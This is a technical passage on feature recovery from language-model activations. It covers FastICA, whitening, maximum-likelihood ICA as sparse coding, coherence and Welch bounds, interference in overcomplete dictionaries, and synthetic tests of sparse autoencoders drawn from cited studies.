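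Kurtosis also misses some non-Gaussian distributions because their excess kurtosis is zero. Hyvärinen and Oja regard such distributions as very rare, but on/off features can come close. If a feature is 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 otherwise, its excess kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, which is 5.1 for p = 0.1, about zero for p = 0.21, and −2 for p = 0.5. For criteria of this kind, Comon (2004), in *Contrasts, Independent Component Analysis, and Blind Deconvolution*, replaces the condition of at most one Gaussian feature with the stricter condition that at most one feature has a zero value of the statistic in use. Very sparse features have kurtosis well above zero, but kurtosis provides almost no information for finding features that are on for about a fifth of inputs, even though independence identifies them by Comon's theorem.

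### FastICA

FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja introduced in the 1990s, is the standard algorithm for this search. It can use kurtosis, but it more often uses a smoother function G. The score of a readout is

(E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])²

where ν is a Gaussian variable with variance 1. The score is zero if y is Gaussian, and it can detect departures in either direction. A common choice is G(y) = log cosh y, which behaves like y²/2 near zero and like |y| − 0.69 for large values. It is in effect a rounded absolute value.

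In the two-feature example, the average of log cosh y is 0.247 for an aligned readout and 0.299 for one at 45 degrees, compared with 0.375 for a Gaussian. The aligned readout is farthest from the Gaussian value, which matches the result from kurtosis. The rounding also removes the dip at 45 degrees.

The main reason to prefer log cosh is its resistance to outliers. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 output values come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and the last one is 10. That single value raises the excess kurtosis from about 0 to nearly 8, which is higher than that of the sparse features in the example, but adds only 0.009 to the average of log cosh y. Delisle and Tan found a few enormous values in language-model activations, so a kurtosis search there could easily find the outliers instead of sparse features. Hyvärinen showed in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*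 that almost any error function can supply the score.

To find one feature direction, FastICA takes the following steps.

1. Start with a random vector w of length 1.
2. Replace w with E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w, where g is the derivative of G and g′ is the derivative of g. For log cosh, g is tanh.
3. Divide w by its length.
4. Stop if the old and new vectors point along the same line, so that the absolute value of their inner product is almost 1. Otherwise return to step 2.

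The sign of the inner product does not matter because w and −w describe the same feature.

The update is an approximate version of Newton's method, which uses second derivatives to choose each step. Newton's method would normally require inverting a d-by-d matrix, the average of z zᵀ g′(wᵀz) minus a multiple of the identity. Hyvärinen and Oja approximate that average by the average of z zᵀ times the average of g′(wᵀz). This shortcut relies on whitening, which makes the average of z zᵀ the identity. The matrix is then a single number times the identity, so inverting it only requires dividing by that number.

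With g(y) = y³, which corresponds to kurtosis, the average of sᵢ(uᵀs)³ is κᵢuᵢ³ + 3uᵢ. Step 2 subtracts 3uᵢ, so each entry of u changes from uᵢ to κᵢuᵢ³. If the features have equal kurtosis, every iteration cubes the ratio between any two entries. A readout that starts 30 degrees from the nearest feature has a ratio of 0.577. The ratio falls to 0.192 after one iteration (an error of 11 degrees), 0.007 after two (0.4 degrees) and less than a millionth after three (practically zero).

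Those numbers assume exact averages. In practice, FastICA uses sample averages, so the sample size limits its final accuracy. Hyvärinen and Oja prove that FastICA converges cubically, or at least quadratically, when the ICA model holds. Ordinary gradient methods converge only linearly and, unlike FastICA, need a step size.

Finding all d directions requires an extra rule, since separate runs could return the same feature repeatedly. The simplest rule, deflation, finds the directions one by one. After each update it subtracts from w its projections on the directions already found and rescales the remainder to length 1. An error in an early direction then constrains every later one. The alternative is to update all the readouts together, collect them as the rows of a matrix W, and replace W with

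(W Wᵀ)^(−1/2) W

This makes the rows orthogonal without favouring any of them, and it has the same form as ZCA whitening. Hyvärinen and Oja also give a version without the matrix square root. It scales W down, then repeatedly replaces it with 1.5 W − 0.5 W Wᵀ W. Each repetition moves the singular values of W closer to 1. For example, a singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 and then 0.995.

FastICA stops when its vectors stop moving, whether or not they match the features. Even a finite sample of pure Gaussian noise has some direction that looks least Gaussian, and FastICA may converge to it. If the features are not independent, the algorithm still returns non-Gaussian directions, but these are not guaranteed to be the feature directions.

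Speed also depends on how well the data fit the model. In *Accelerating likelihood optimization for ICA on real signals*, Ablin, Cardoso and Gramfort (2018) found that many fast algorithms of a closely related family are very fast on simulated mixtures but slow down severely on real signals. Their approximations are accurate only when the data are mixtures of independent features. *Picard*, an algorithm by the same researchers, improves its estimate of the second derivatives as it runs. According to *Faster ICA under orthogonal constraint* (2017), its orthogonal version reaches the same solutions as FastICA in less time on real data.

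### ICA as sparse coding with a square dictionary

ICA can also start from an assumed distribution for the features. Maximum-likelihood ICA looks for the matrix W = A⁻¹ under which the measurements are most probable. If each feature has density p, the log-likelihood of one measurement is

Σ log p(wᵢᵀx) + log |det W|

where wᵢᵀ is row i of W. The determinant term accounts for how much W stretches or compresses space.

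The Laplace density, proportional to exp(−√2|s|), is a natural choice for sparse features because it has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is then −√2‖Wx‖₁ + log |det W|. The first term is larger for codes with a smaller L1 norm, and the second prevents W from shrinking to zero. For whitened data and orthogonal W, the determinant is 1 or −1, so the second term is zero. Maximum likelihood then selects the rotation with the smallest average ‖Wz‖₁, which is the score in the third column of the table.

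Sparse coding with a square orthogonal dictionary A leads to the same rule. Multiplying by Aᵀ preserves lengths, so the squared reconstruction error ‖z − A ŝ‖² equals ‖Aᵀz − ŝ‖². The best code is therefore Aᵀz with each entry shrunk towards zero, as in the case of a single direction. As λ approaches zero, the code approaches Aᵀz. The squared error then shrinks in proportion to λ², but the penalty shrinks only in proportion to λ, so the penalty determines the best dictionary. That dictionary has the smallest average ‖Aᵀz‖₁, which is the maximum-likelihood ICA solution with W = Aᵀ.

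If the measurements contain Gaussian noise with variance σ² and the features have the Laplace density, the sparse-coding objective gives the most probable code when λ = 2√2 σ², so letting λ go to zero corresponds to removing the noise. Maximum-likelihood ICA with a Laplace density is thus the special case of sparse coding with no noise and as many features as dimensions. This case excludes the overcomplete dictionaries that Olshausen and Field studied, which have more columns than rows and therefore no inverse W. The practical algorithms can also differ in a smaller way on unwhitened data, because sparse coding controls scale by fixing the lengths of the dictionary's columns, while ICA uses the determinant.

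Bell and Sejnowski reached the same likelihood through neural networks. Their method, infomax, adjusts the weights of a network with nonlinear outputs to maximize the entropy of those outputs. Hyvärinen and Oja cite several proofs that infomax is equivalent to maximum likelihood if each output function is the cumulative distribution function of the corresponding feature.

The equivalence depends on the assumed density. Hyvärinen and Oja say this density need not be exact and it is enough to know whether each feature has heavier or lighter tails than a Gaussian, but getting that wrong can make the result badly wrong. For example, if two independent features have uniform distributions with variance 1, the mean absolute output is 0.866 for a readout aligned with one feature and 0.816 for a readout at 45 degrees. Minimizing the L1 norm therefore selects 45 degrees, the worst possible angle. FastICA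 avoids this error because its score measures distance from a Gaussian whether the tails are heavier or lighter.

The distinction also explains the earlier example of the four points (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). After whitening, the points lie √2 from the origin. Their L1 norm is 1.41 on the original axes and 2 after a 45-degree rotation, so ICA with a Laplace density keeps the original axes, as sparse coding does. The excess kurtosis is −1 on the original axes and −2 after the rotation, so FastICA returns the rotated axes.

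### Whitening as a convenience

Whitening adds no information about the features, so it is not what makes them recoverable. Whitening that keeps every component is an invertible map, so anyone with the whitened data and the map can reconstruct the original measurements exactly. Two dictionaries therefore produce the same distribution of measurements after whitening if and only if they did before, which is why Comon's theorem does not involve whitening.

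The benefits of whitening are computational. It makes the search smaller, and the FastICA update requires less computation. Whitening remains a standard first step in recent work such as *FastICA with Learned Scores from the Empirical Characteristic Function* (2026).

ICA does not require uncorrelated outputs. Hyvärinen and Oja describe them as a convenience, and the likelihood formula applies to any invertible W. *Faster independent component analysis by preconditioning with Hessian approximations* (Ablin, Cardoso and Gramfort, 2017) introduced *Picard*, whose original version maximises the likelihood without an orthogonality constraint. Albera, Ferréol and colleagues went further with ICAR, an algorithm that ignores covariances and uses only fourth-order statistics. In their simulations, it separated the sources despite Gaussian noise with unknown correlations between sensors. Such noise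 distorts the covariance matrix, and therefore the whitening step, but adds nothing to fourth-order cumulants (excess kurtosis is a normalised fourth-order cumulant).

Whitening also has a statistical drawback. Comon warns that whitening first is not always optimal, because it puts much more weight on second-order statistics than on higher ones. An orthogonal method treats the sample covariance matrix as exact, so the later search for a rotation cannot correct errors in it.

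Two independent features with variance 1 typically have a sample correlation of about 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 inputs. Whitening removes this accidental correlation too, which leaves the true feature directions about 1.8 degrees away from a right angle. Since the method can return only perpendicular directions, at best it misses each one by about 0.9 degrees. Maximum-likelihood ICA with a Laplace density and no orthogonality constraint avoids this error in the noiseless example with sparse features. Most of the non-zero measurements lie exactly on the two feature lines, and any small tilt raises the L1 norm by more than the accidental correlation could offset, so the true directions are an exact local optimum even with only 1,000 inputs.

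The error grows with the number of features, because each direction has to be perpendicular to all the others. For 768 features it is about ½√(767/n) radians in whitened coordinates, which is 2.5 degrees with 100,000 inputs and 0.25 degrees with 10 million. Heavy tails add another kind of sampling error because, as *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis* (2014) notes, the variance of a sample variance depends on kurtosis. For a feature with variance 1, the variance of the sample variance is about (κ + 2)/n, which is 9/n for the sparse features in the example and 2/n for a Gaussian. If the features are independent, these errors mainly change the lengths of the whitened feature directions and have little effect on their angles.

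With millions of inputs, exact decorrelation therefore loses little accuracy relative to the computation it saves, provided that the features are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, an orthogonal method cannot recover all of the directions correctly, even with unlimited data. An unconstrained method still can, if the features are sparse enough for the feature lines to stand out.

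## Theory: what changes when features outnumber dimensions

When there are as many features as dimensions and the dictionary is known, multiplying the measurement by the dictionary's inverse recovers every feature exactly. When there are more features than dimensions (m > d), the dictionary has no inverse. Whitening also can't make all the feature directions perpendicular, because a d-dimensional space can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions.

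### Why no linear readout is exact

A linear readout multiplies the measurement x by a matrix R with one row per feature. Since x = A s, the output is R A s, which equals s for every input only if R A is the m-by-m identity matrix. The identity has rank m, but R A has rank at most d because every output is computed from the same d numbers. When m > d, some readouts must therefore respond to features other than their own.

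The size of this response has a lower limit. Scale each readout so that it gives its own feature a weight of 1. The diagonal entries of R A are then all 1 and add up to m. In a matrix of rank d or less, the sum of the diagonal is at most √d times the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so the squared entries add up to at least m²/d. The diagonal accounts for m of this total, and the remainder is spread over m(m − 1) unwanted weights:

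mean squared unwanted weight ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1))

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, learned dictionaries of up to m = 16,384 directions for Pythia-160M, a small language model whose activations have d = 768 dimensions. For these values, the limit is 0.00124, which corresponds to a typical weight of 0.035. One weight of this size does little harm, but when an input has 80 active features, 80 of these weights add up.

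### Coherence and unique sparse codes

Exact recovery therefore needs a nonlinear method that exploits sparsity, and it is possible only if no other equally sparse code fits the measurement. Overlapping directions make this harder. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine between two different feature directions. According to a classical result that Valentin and colleagues take from Tropp and Gilbert, a code with k active features is unique, and standard algorithms will find it, if

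k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

To prove uniqueness, suppose that two different codes, each with at most k active features, give the same measurement. Their difference v has at most 2k non-zero entries and satisfies A v = 0. Let vᵢ be its largest entry in absolute value. Taking the inner product of A v with aᵢ shows that vᵢ must cancel the sum of the other entries, each multiplied by the cosine between its column and aᵢ. That sum has at most 2k − 1 terms, none larger than μ|vᵢ|, so it can cancel vᵢ only if μ(2k − 1) is at least 1, which means that k is at least (1 + 1/μ)/2.

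The three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have a coherence of 0.8, so the guarantee covers only one active feature. Two active features can't be identified uniquely, because the measurement (1, 1) could be 1 times the first direction plus 1 times the second, or 0.25 times the first plus 1.25 times the third.

Coherence cannot be arbitrarily small when m > d. If the directions have length 1 and the readout is R = Aᵀ, the unwanted weights are the cosines between directions, so the limit on linear readouts is also a limit on cosines. The largest cosine is at least as big as the root-mean-square cosine, which gives the Welch bound:

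μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

A dictionary meets this bound only if every pair of directions has the same absolute cosine and the directions form a tight frame, meaning that A Aᵀ is a multiple of the identity. The simplest overcomplete example is three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, where every pair has absolute cosine 1/2.

For d = 768 and m = 16,384, the bound puts μ at 0.035 or more. The guarantee then requires k < 14.7, so it covers at most 14 active features. A smaller dictionary of 4,096 directions raises this only to 15. The limit of 14 assumes a dictionary that meets the bound exactly, which is impossible with 16,384 directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that 1/μ must be an odd integer for any dictionary that meets the bound, unless m is d, d + 1 or 2d, and here 1/μ would have to be 28.4. If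 the 16,384 directions are random, the largest cosine among their 134 million pairs is typically about 0.2, and the guarantee covers only two active features.

Researchers run sparse autoencoders and similar methods well beyond this range. Valentin and colleagues used 20, 40 and 80 active features, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) used 40. Mendoza-Smith (2026) proves recovery conditions for a special kind of dictionary in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, but warns that these conditions motivate the design and are not guarantees for the trained models.

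Recovery can still be possible beyond the guarantee, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and has to hold for the worst combination of features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with red, green and blue as the three directions in a plane. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) produce the same measurement, so three active colours are too many. But if at most two colours are present, in positive amounts, the measurement determines the amounts. The coherence guarantee covers only one active colour because it also allows for negative amounts.

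Coherence also depends only on the worst pair, so one near-duplicate in a large dictionary voids the guarantee for every input. The restricted isometry property, a finer condition, requires A s to have nearly the same length as s for every sufficiently sparse s. Random dictionaries satisfy it with high probability for many more active features than coherence allows. But checking it for a given dictionary is NP-hard, as Mendoza-Smith notes, so nobody can routinely certify a learned dictionary this way.

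### What whitening guarantees

Suppose the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The whitened dictionary B then satisfies B Bᵀ = I, as in the square case. With more features than dimensions, this makes B a tight frame but no longer makes the directions perpendicular.

The whitened directions no longer all have length 1 either. Their squared lengths add up to d, so the average squared length is d/m, but individual directions can be longer or shorter. If all the directions have the same length, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs, including each direction paired with itself, add up to m²/d, the smallest possible total. Whitening then achieves the lowest root-mean-square cosine possible for a dictionary of that size, which is the value given by the Welch bound.

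The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) show what happens when the lengths differ. The covariance matrix is

C = A Aᵀ = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 1.64]]

It has eigenvalue 2 along the third direction and eigenvalue 1 perpendicular to it. Whitening therefore shrinks every vector's component along the third direction by a factor of √2.

| Pair of directions | Cosine before whitening | Cosine after whitening |
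|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0 | −0.32 |
| First and third | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Second and third | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Root mean square | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The root-mean-square cosine is slightly above the Welch bound of 0.50 because the whitened directions have unequal squared lengths (0.82, 0.68 and 0.50). Whitening also makes the first two directions overlap, although they were perpendicular before.

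No such limit applies to the largest cosine, even when the lengths are equal. For example, four directions of length 1 in the plane could lie at 0, 5, 90 and 95 degrees. The directions at 0 and 90 degrees are perpendicular, as are those at 5 and 95 degrees, so A Aᵀ is twice the identity. The data are then already white apart from their scale, so whitening leaves every angle unchanged, including the 5-degree angle between the first two directions, which has a cosine of 0.996.

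Four evenly spaced directions, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, have the same covariance matrix and the same root-mean-square cosine, 0.577, but a largest cosine of only 0.707. A method that uses only covariances cannot distinguish the two dictionaries. The same can happen in high dimensions, because any collection of complete sets of perpendicular directions is a tight frame, even if some of the sets almost coincide.

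Because whitening is invertible, it also doesn't change which measurements have a unique sparse code. But it can improve the performance of methods that rely on inner products with the feature directions, including the encoder of a sparse autoencoder.

### Interference

Take a tight frame whose directions all have length 1, and estimate feature i with the readout aᵢᵀx. The result is

aᵢᵀx = sᵢ + Σ cos(aᵢ, aⱼ) sⱼ

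where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is the interference. Suppose that k randomly chosen features are active, each with value 1 or −1 at random. The signs make the cross terms average to zero, so the variance of the interference is the expected sum of the squared cosines between aᵢ and the active directions. In a tight frame with equal lengths, the squared cosines between aᵢ and all the other directions add up to m/d − 1. An inactive feature therefore receives interference with variance

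k(m − d) / (d(m − 1))

which is close to k/d when m is much larger than d. An active feature receives slightly less, because only k − 1 other features are active.

For k = 80, d = 768 and m = 16,384, the interference has variance 0.099 and standard deviation 0.32, compared with a true signal of size 1. This would be tolerable for a single feature, but it affects more than 16,000 inactive features. The table shows how many of them have a readout larger than 1/2 in absolute value, assuming the interference is roughly Gaussian.

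| Active features | Variance of interference | Standard deviation | Inactive features with a readout above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.16 | 25 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.22 | 400 |
| 80 | 0.099 | 0.32 | 1,800 |
| 160 | 0.199 | 0.45 | 4,200 |

Keeping only the 80 largest readouts, as a Top-K autoencoder would, removes most of these errors, but about 36 of the 80 would still be inactive features, and the same number of active ones would be missing. No other linear readout has less interference on average, since the tight frame already meets the lower limit that any linear readout can reach. In real data, some features are much stronger than others, which makes the strong ones easier to detect and the weak ones harder.

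### Recovery with a single threshold

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove conditions under which a readout of this kind still identifies the active features. Their decoder takes the inner product of the measurement with each direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, much like the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the decoder succeeds if its output is non-zero for exactly the active features.

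In their first theorem each feature is active independently with the same probability. For a tight frame with directions of length 1, the decoder succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if the expected number of active features k satisfies

k ≤ d · (1/(8 log(2m/ε)) − μ/6)

The proof first bounds the variance of the interference by k/d. It then uses Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent variables is far from its mean, to show that probably none of the m features has an error. This step produces the logarithm. If μ is well below 1/log m, the allowed number of active features grows like d/log m.

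Whitening supplies one of the theorem's two conditions, a tight dictionary, but does not ensure the other, low coherence. For dictionaries that are not tight, the limit on k shrinks in proportion to the largest eigenvalue of A Aᵀ. If one principal direction has ten times the average variance, the limit falls to a tenth as many active features. Whitening removes this reduction, although features whose whitened directions are unusually short become harder to detect.

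Ivanitskiy and colleagues also study the worst case, where the decoder has to succeed for every possible set of k active features. For dictionaries that meet the Welch bound (with m > d + 1), they show that the largest possible k is half of 1/μ, up to rounding, which is of order √d. This is almost the same number as in the classical guarantee, but it is an exact limit for this decoder, so with more active features the decoder fails on at least one set.

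The random-case bound grows faster than the worst-case bound, as d/log m rather than √d, but its constants make it smaller at the size of Pythia-160M. With d = 768, m = 16,384, ε = 0.1 and μ at the Welch bound, the random-case theorem covers an expected 3 active features, while the worst-case guarantee covers 14. The theorem covers none unless μ is below 0.059, a condition that random directions don't meet. With d = 12,288 and the same ratio of features to dimensions, the theorem covers 81 active features and the worst-case guarantee covers 57. Neither result explains how a one-step decoder could identify 80 features exactly in a small model, and the interference calculation suggests that it can't.

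### Independent component analysis with more features than dimensions

Classical ICA returns d perpendicular directions in whitened space, so when m > d it has to miss or merge some features. For example, it can merge the four features with directions at 0, 5, 90 and 95 degrees into two. Suppose the features are independent and have the same positive excess kurtosis κ. After whitening, the excess kurtosis of a readout w is still Σ uᵢ⁴ κ, where uᵢ is now the inner product of w with whitened direction i. It is highest halfway between the near-duplicates, at 2.5 and 92.5 degrees, where it is 0.498κ, compared with 0.496κ at the true directions. ICA with the kurtosis criterion therefore returns the directions at 2.5 and 92.5 degrees, neither of which belongs to a feature.

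The kurtosis criterion fails differently for the three directions 120 degrees apart. Σ uᵢ⁴ equals 1/2 at every angle, so all readouts have the same excess kurtosis and the criterion cannot distinguish the feature directions from any others. But the features are not Gaussian, and the data still contain information about their directions. Sixth-order statistics depend on Σ uᵢ⁶, which varies with the angle and is largest on the three feature lines. The distribution of the measurements can therefore determine an overcomplete dictionary, and Wang and Seigal's condition describes when it does.

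When there are more features than dimensions (m > d), knowing the dictionary is no longer enough to determine the features' values. In the square case, each measurement x has exactly one code, A⁻¹x, and maximum-likelihood ICA only has to evaluate the probability of that code. With m > d, infinitely many codes fit each measurement, and its likelihood is an integral over all of them. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the integral is over 15,616 dimensions. Overcomplete ICA therefore needs a way to approximate the likelihood and a nonlinear method to infer the features. Sparse coding avoids the integral by using only the most probable code, and overcomplete ICA with Laplace-distributed features becomes sparse coding if it does the same.

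Larger dictionaries also need more data. Valentin and colleagues cite a lower bound by Jung, Eldar and Görtz showing that, when feature strengths are Gaussian, the number of samples has to grow with the square of the number of directions. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 directions would then require 16 times as many samples.

### One-step encoders and full sparse inference

A sparse autoencoder estimates all its features in one step, so its encoder has to handle the interference in that step. Iterative methods, such as orthogonal matching pursuit, can remove interference as they go.

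1. Start with the measurement as the residual.
2. Find the direction that has the largest absolute inner product with the residual, and add it to the active set.
3. Refit the values of all the features in the active set by least squares.
4. Subtract the resulting reconstruction from the measurement to get a new residual.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the active set has k features.

After each subtraction, the features found so far no longer interfere with the search for the next one. A one-step encoder cannot subtract features in this way, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. Mendoza-Smith credits O'Neill and colleagues with formalising this gap in 2025, and cites earlier work in which replacing a trained encoder with an iterative algorithm improved reconstruction.

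Nelson and colleagues measured the gap in simulated data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, 40 active features per input and no noise. They trained pairs of sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and matched the learned directions across each pair. They then computed the overlap in active features, which is the number active in both autoencoders divided by the number active in either. With a one-step encoder that kept the 40 largest values by magnitude, the overlap was 0.49. Replacing that encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, while keeping the same learned dictionaries, raised the overlap to 0.91, so the encoder was responsible for much of the disagreement.

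Nelson and colleagues then trained an encoder with five steps. Each step updates the code using the measurement multiplied by an encoder matrix and the previous code multiplied by a learned matrix. If the encoder matrix is Aᵀ and the learned matrix is I − AᵀA, each step subtracts the current reconstruction from the measurement and reads out the remainder. The overlap rose to 0.997 and the squared reconstruction error fell from 0.32 to 0.001. A standard Top-K autoencoder reached an overlap of only 0.11, but the comparison is unfair because the simulated features could be negative and the autoencoder's code normally allows only positive values.

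These improvements did not carry over to a real network. On activations from Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder reduced the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between runs fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Orthogonal matching pursuit also gave less consistent codes than the trained one-step encoder. Nelson and colleagues attribute the five-step encoder's result to difficulties in optimisation. Another possible explanation is that the activations are not exact sums of 40 features. Many different codes may then fit them about equally well, and a more powerful encoder can reach more of them.

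*DB-KSVD* also gives reason to doubt that the encoder is the main obstacle in practice. It uses matching pursuit, a simpler relative of orthogonal matching pursuit, throughout training, and its dictionaries perform about as well as those of sparse autoencoders on most of the benchmark measures tested. Valentin and colleagues suggest that both methods may be close to the theoretical limit. But the scores could also be similar because the benchmarks are not sensitive to errors in the feature directions.

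### Do incoherent weights mean correct weights?

Low coherence makes inference easier, so researchers have tried to enforce it during training. Without this constraint, learned dictionaries can contain many almost identical directions. Valentin and colleagues found this in their dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2,304-dimensional activations, especially when few features were active. Even one pair of directions with a cosine near 1 makes the coherence guarantee useless. There were fewer near-duplicates in a variant of their method that learns the dictionary in groups, fitting each group to what the earlier ones left unexplained.

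Miller, Draye and Schölkopf used a more direct approach in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026). They fine-tuned a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features for the same model and added a penalty on the squared inner products between its decoder directions. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen features at each step, so any given pair was penalized about once every 4,096 steps. They then froze the decoder, inserted the autoencoder into the language model and fine-tuned the model around it.

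Miller and colleagues tested whether the features had become easier to manipulate separately by replacing the feature for one male first name with the feature for another while the model solved arithmetic problems. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not change significantly. Other measures of interference were less consistent. Compared with no penalty, slightly more of the original answer survived the swap with the strongest penalty, but less survived with the two weaker ones.

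A penalty on squared cosines has the same limitation as whitening. Among dictionaries of unit-length directions, every tight frame minimizes it. The directions at 0, 5, 90 and 95 degrees therefore have the same penalty as four evenly spaced ones, as do two identical directions at 0 degrees and two at 90. Raising the cosines to the fourth power would separate these cases. The sum of fourth powers over pairs is 1.97 for the near-duplicates and 1 for the evenly spaced directions.

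Nelson and colleagues penalise squared cosines only among the features with the largest encoder values on the same input. For each input, they take the top 80 features, twice the number that the code keeps, and add up the squared cosines between each feature's direction and the other 79. They measure overlap as the average of these sums, which would be about 79/768, or 0.10, for random directions in 768 dimensions. On Pythia-160M, the penalty reduced this measure from 0.18 to 0.11, so the selected directions overlapped almost as little as random ones. Orthogonal matching pursuit then gave more consistent codes across runs, with the overlap between active sets rising from 0.40 to 0.47. The autoencoder's own codes became less consistent, with the overlap between their active sets falling from 0.63 to 0.53.

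Even perfect consistency between runs would not show that the directions are correct, because two runs can be wrong in the same way. Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a minimum requirement for finding the true features. They also prove that agreement must be checked for the codes as well as the dictionary, because some dictionaries allow different codes with the same sparsity and reconstruction error.

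Incoherence is even weaker evidence that a dictionary is correct. Applying the same rotation to every direction in a dictionary preserves the cosines between them, so any incoherent dictionary has infinitely many equally incoherent rotations, almost all of them wrong. Only the fit to the data can distinguish them.

A penalty can also push the learned directions away from the true ones. If two true directions have a cosine of 0.8, the angle between them is 37 degrees. A method that forces its directions to be perpendicular misses each of them by about 27 degrees if it divides the error evenly. Whitening solves this problem for uncorrelated features in the square case, but with more features than dimensions, some true directions may remain close together. Requiring low coherence then adds an assumption about the features.

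A second simulation by Nelson and colleagues shows how this assumption can fail. They drew the true directions in clusters, so that some overlapped strongly. With a one-step encoder, the penalty reduced the overlap from 0.23 to 0.10 and raised the agreement between runs from 0.39 to 0.50. The five-step encoder, trained with the same penalty, reached an agreement of 0.87 and a reconstruction error of 0.04, compared with about 0.3 for the one-step encoder. Its directions had an overlap of 0.23, the same as the one-step encoder's without the penalty.

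## Synthetic tests: independent features, correlated features and what whitening does to each

In theory, whitening separates overlapping feature directions when the features are uncorrelated. Researchers can test this on synthetic data, where the true directions are known, and see what happens when the features are correlated.

### Two features in two dimensions

Sarawatula and Klindt tested the smallest case exhaustively. They took 10,000 points from a uniform grid on a square, then rotated and transformed them to produce two heavy-tailed features. A random 2-by-2 dictionary mixed these into two measured dimensions. A candidate dictionary has two directions of length 1, so two angles describe it. They tried 1,024 values for each angle, which gave 1,048,576 candidates.

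Each candidate W received a sparsity score and a recovery score. The sparsity score is 1 divided by the average L1 norm of the codes W⁻¹x, so sparser codes score higher. The recovery score is the average absolute cosine between the candidate directions and the true ones, using the better of the two possible pairings. The test uses no training algorithm, so the scores show which solution a perfect optimiser would reach.

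Before whitening, the sparsest candidates were not the ones closest to the true directions. After whitening, the two scores peaked at the same candidates.

The earlier example with directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) shows when this mismatch arises. Suppose the two features are independent and have Laplace distributions with variance 1. The true dictionary then gives codes with an average L1 norm of 1.41, but the principal directions of the data give a lower average of 1.34. After whitening, the true directions still give 1.41, and the worst perpendicular pair gives 1.50.

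Unlike in the Laplace case, when features are exactly zero on most inputs, the true dictionary can get a better sparsity score than the principal directions without whitening. If the dictionary's directions have length 1, the L1 norm of a code can't be smaller than the length of the measurement, and the true dictionary reaches this minimum whenever only one feature is active. With each feature active on 20% of inputs at a fixed strength, the true dictionary scores 0.89 and the principal directions score 1.02, where lower is better. The features in the simulation had heavy tails but came from a continuous grid, so they are closer to the Laplace case.

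The sparsity score formula in the paper's main text leaves out the inverse, but the appendix includes it. Without the inverse, two copies of one feature direction would score as well as the correct pair even after whitening, so the plots probably use the appendix's version.

The simulation is also narrower than the claims Sarawatula and Klindt draw from it. It covers two features in two dimensions with no noise, so it does not test an overcomplete dictionary. Rotating a square of points generally makes the coordinates dependent, so the features were probably not fully independent. Sarawatula and Klindt say that whitening makes the landscape more convex and improves its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) at the optimum, but they infer this from the shapes of plotted surfaces and report no measurements of the Hessian. The landscape can't be convex in the strict sense, because swapping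 the two directions and flipping their signs gives eight equally good optima.

### More features than dimensions, with stretched inputs

Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, trained sparse autoencoders on a slightly larger problem. They drew 16 random unit vectors in eight dimensions as features and made two features active on each input, with strengths between 0.5 and 1.5. They then stretched the data by a different factor along each axis. They were studying the final layer of a neural network, which amplifies some directions of the activations more than others, but the test applies to any data with unequal variances.

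The recovery score is the cosine between each learned direction and the true direction paired with it, averaged over all pairs, after the learned directions are mapped back to the original, unwhitened space. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Largest stretch factor divided by smallest | Mean cosine with true directions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.913 |
| 3 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.744 |
| 30 | 0.633 |
| 100 | 0.506 |

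When stretch factors differ by a factor of 100, variances differ by a factor of roughly 10,000. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions in eight dimensions would also score about 0.5 after pairing, so at this ratio the autoencoder recovers almost nothing.

The stretching loses no information, because dividing by the known factors undoes it exactly. When Xiao and Wilson divided by these factors before training, recovery returned to 0.913 at every ratio. It stayed at about that level when they added a little noise before the stretching.

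In separate, shorter runs at a ratio of 100, Xiao and Wilson undid the stretch only in the training error, so the encoder still received stretched inputs. Recovery was 0.628, compared with 0.484 for ordinary training and 0.818 when they undid the stretch everywhere. Both the encoder's inputs and the weighting of errors therefore matter. Sarawatula and Klindt do the reverse for language models, giving the encoder whitened inputs and measuring the error in the original coordinates. Xiao and Wilson do not list this combination among their controls.

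Removing a known stretch helps only if the features were generated before the stretch was applied. Xiao and Wilson kept the same stretch factors but generated the sparse features directly in the final coordinates, so there was no distortion to undo. Training on the unmodified data gave a recovery of 0.836, and dividing the data by the stretch factors reduced it to 0.482. When the features were generated before the stretch, recovery was 0.503 without the division and 0.836 with it.

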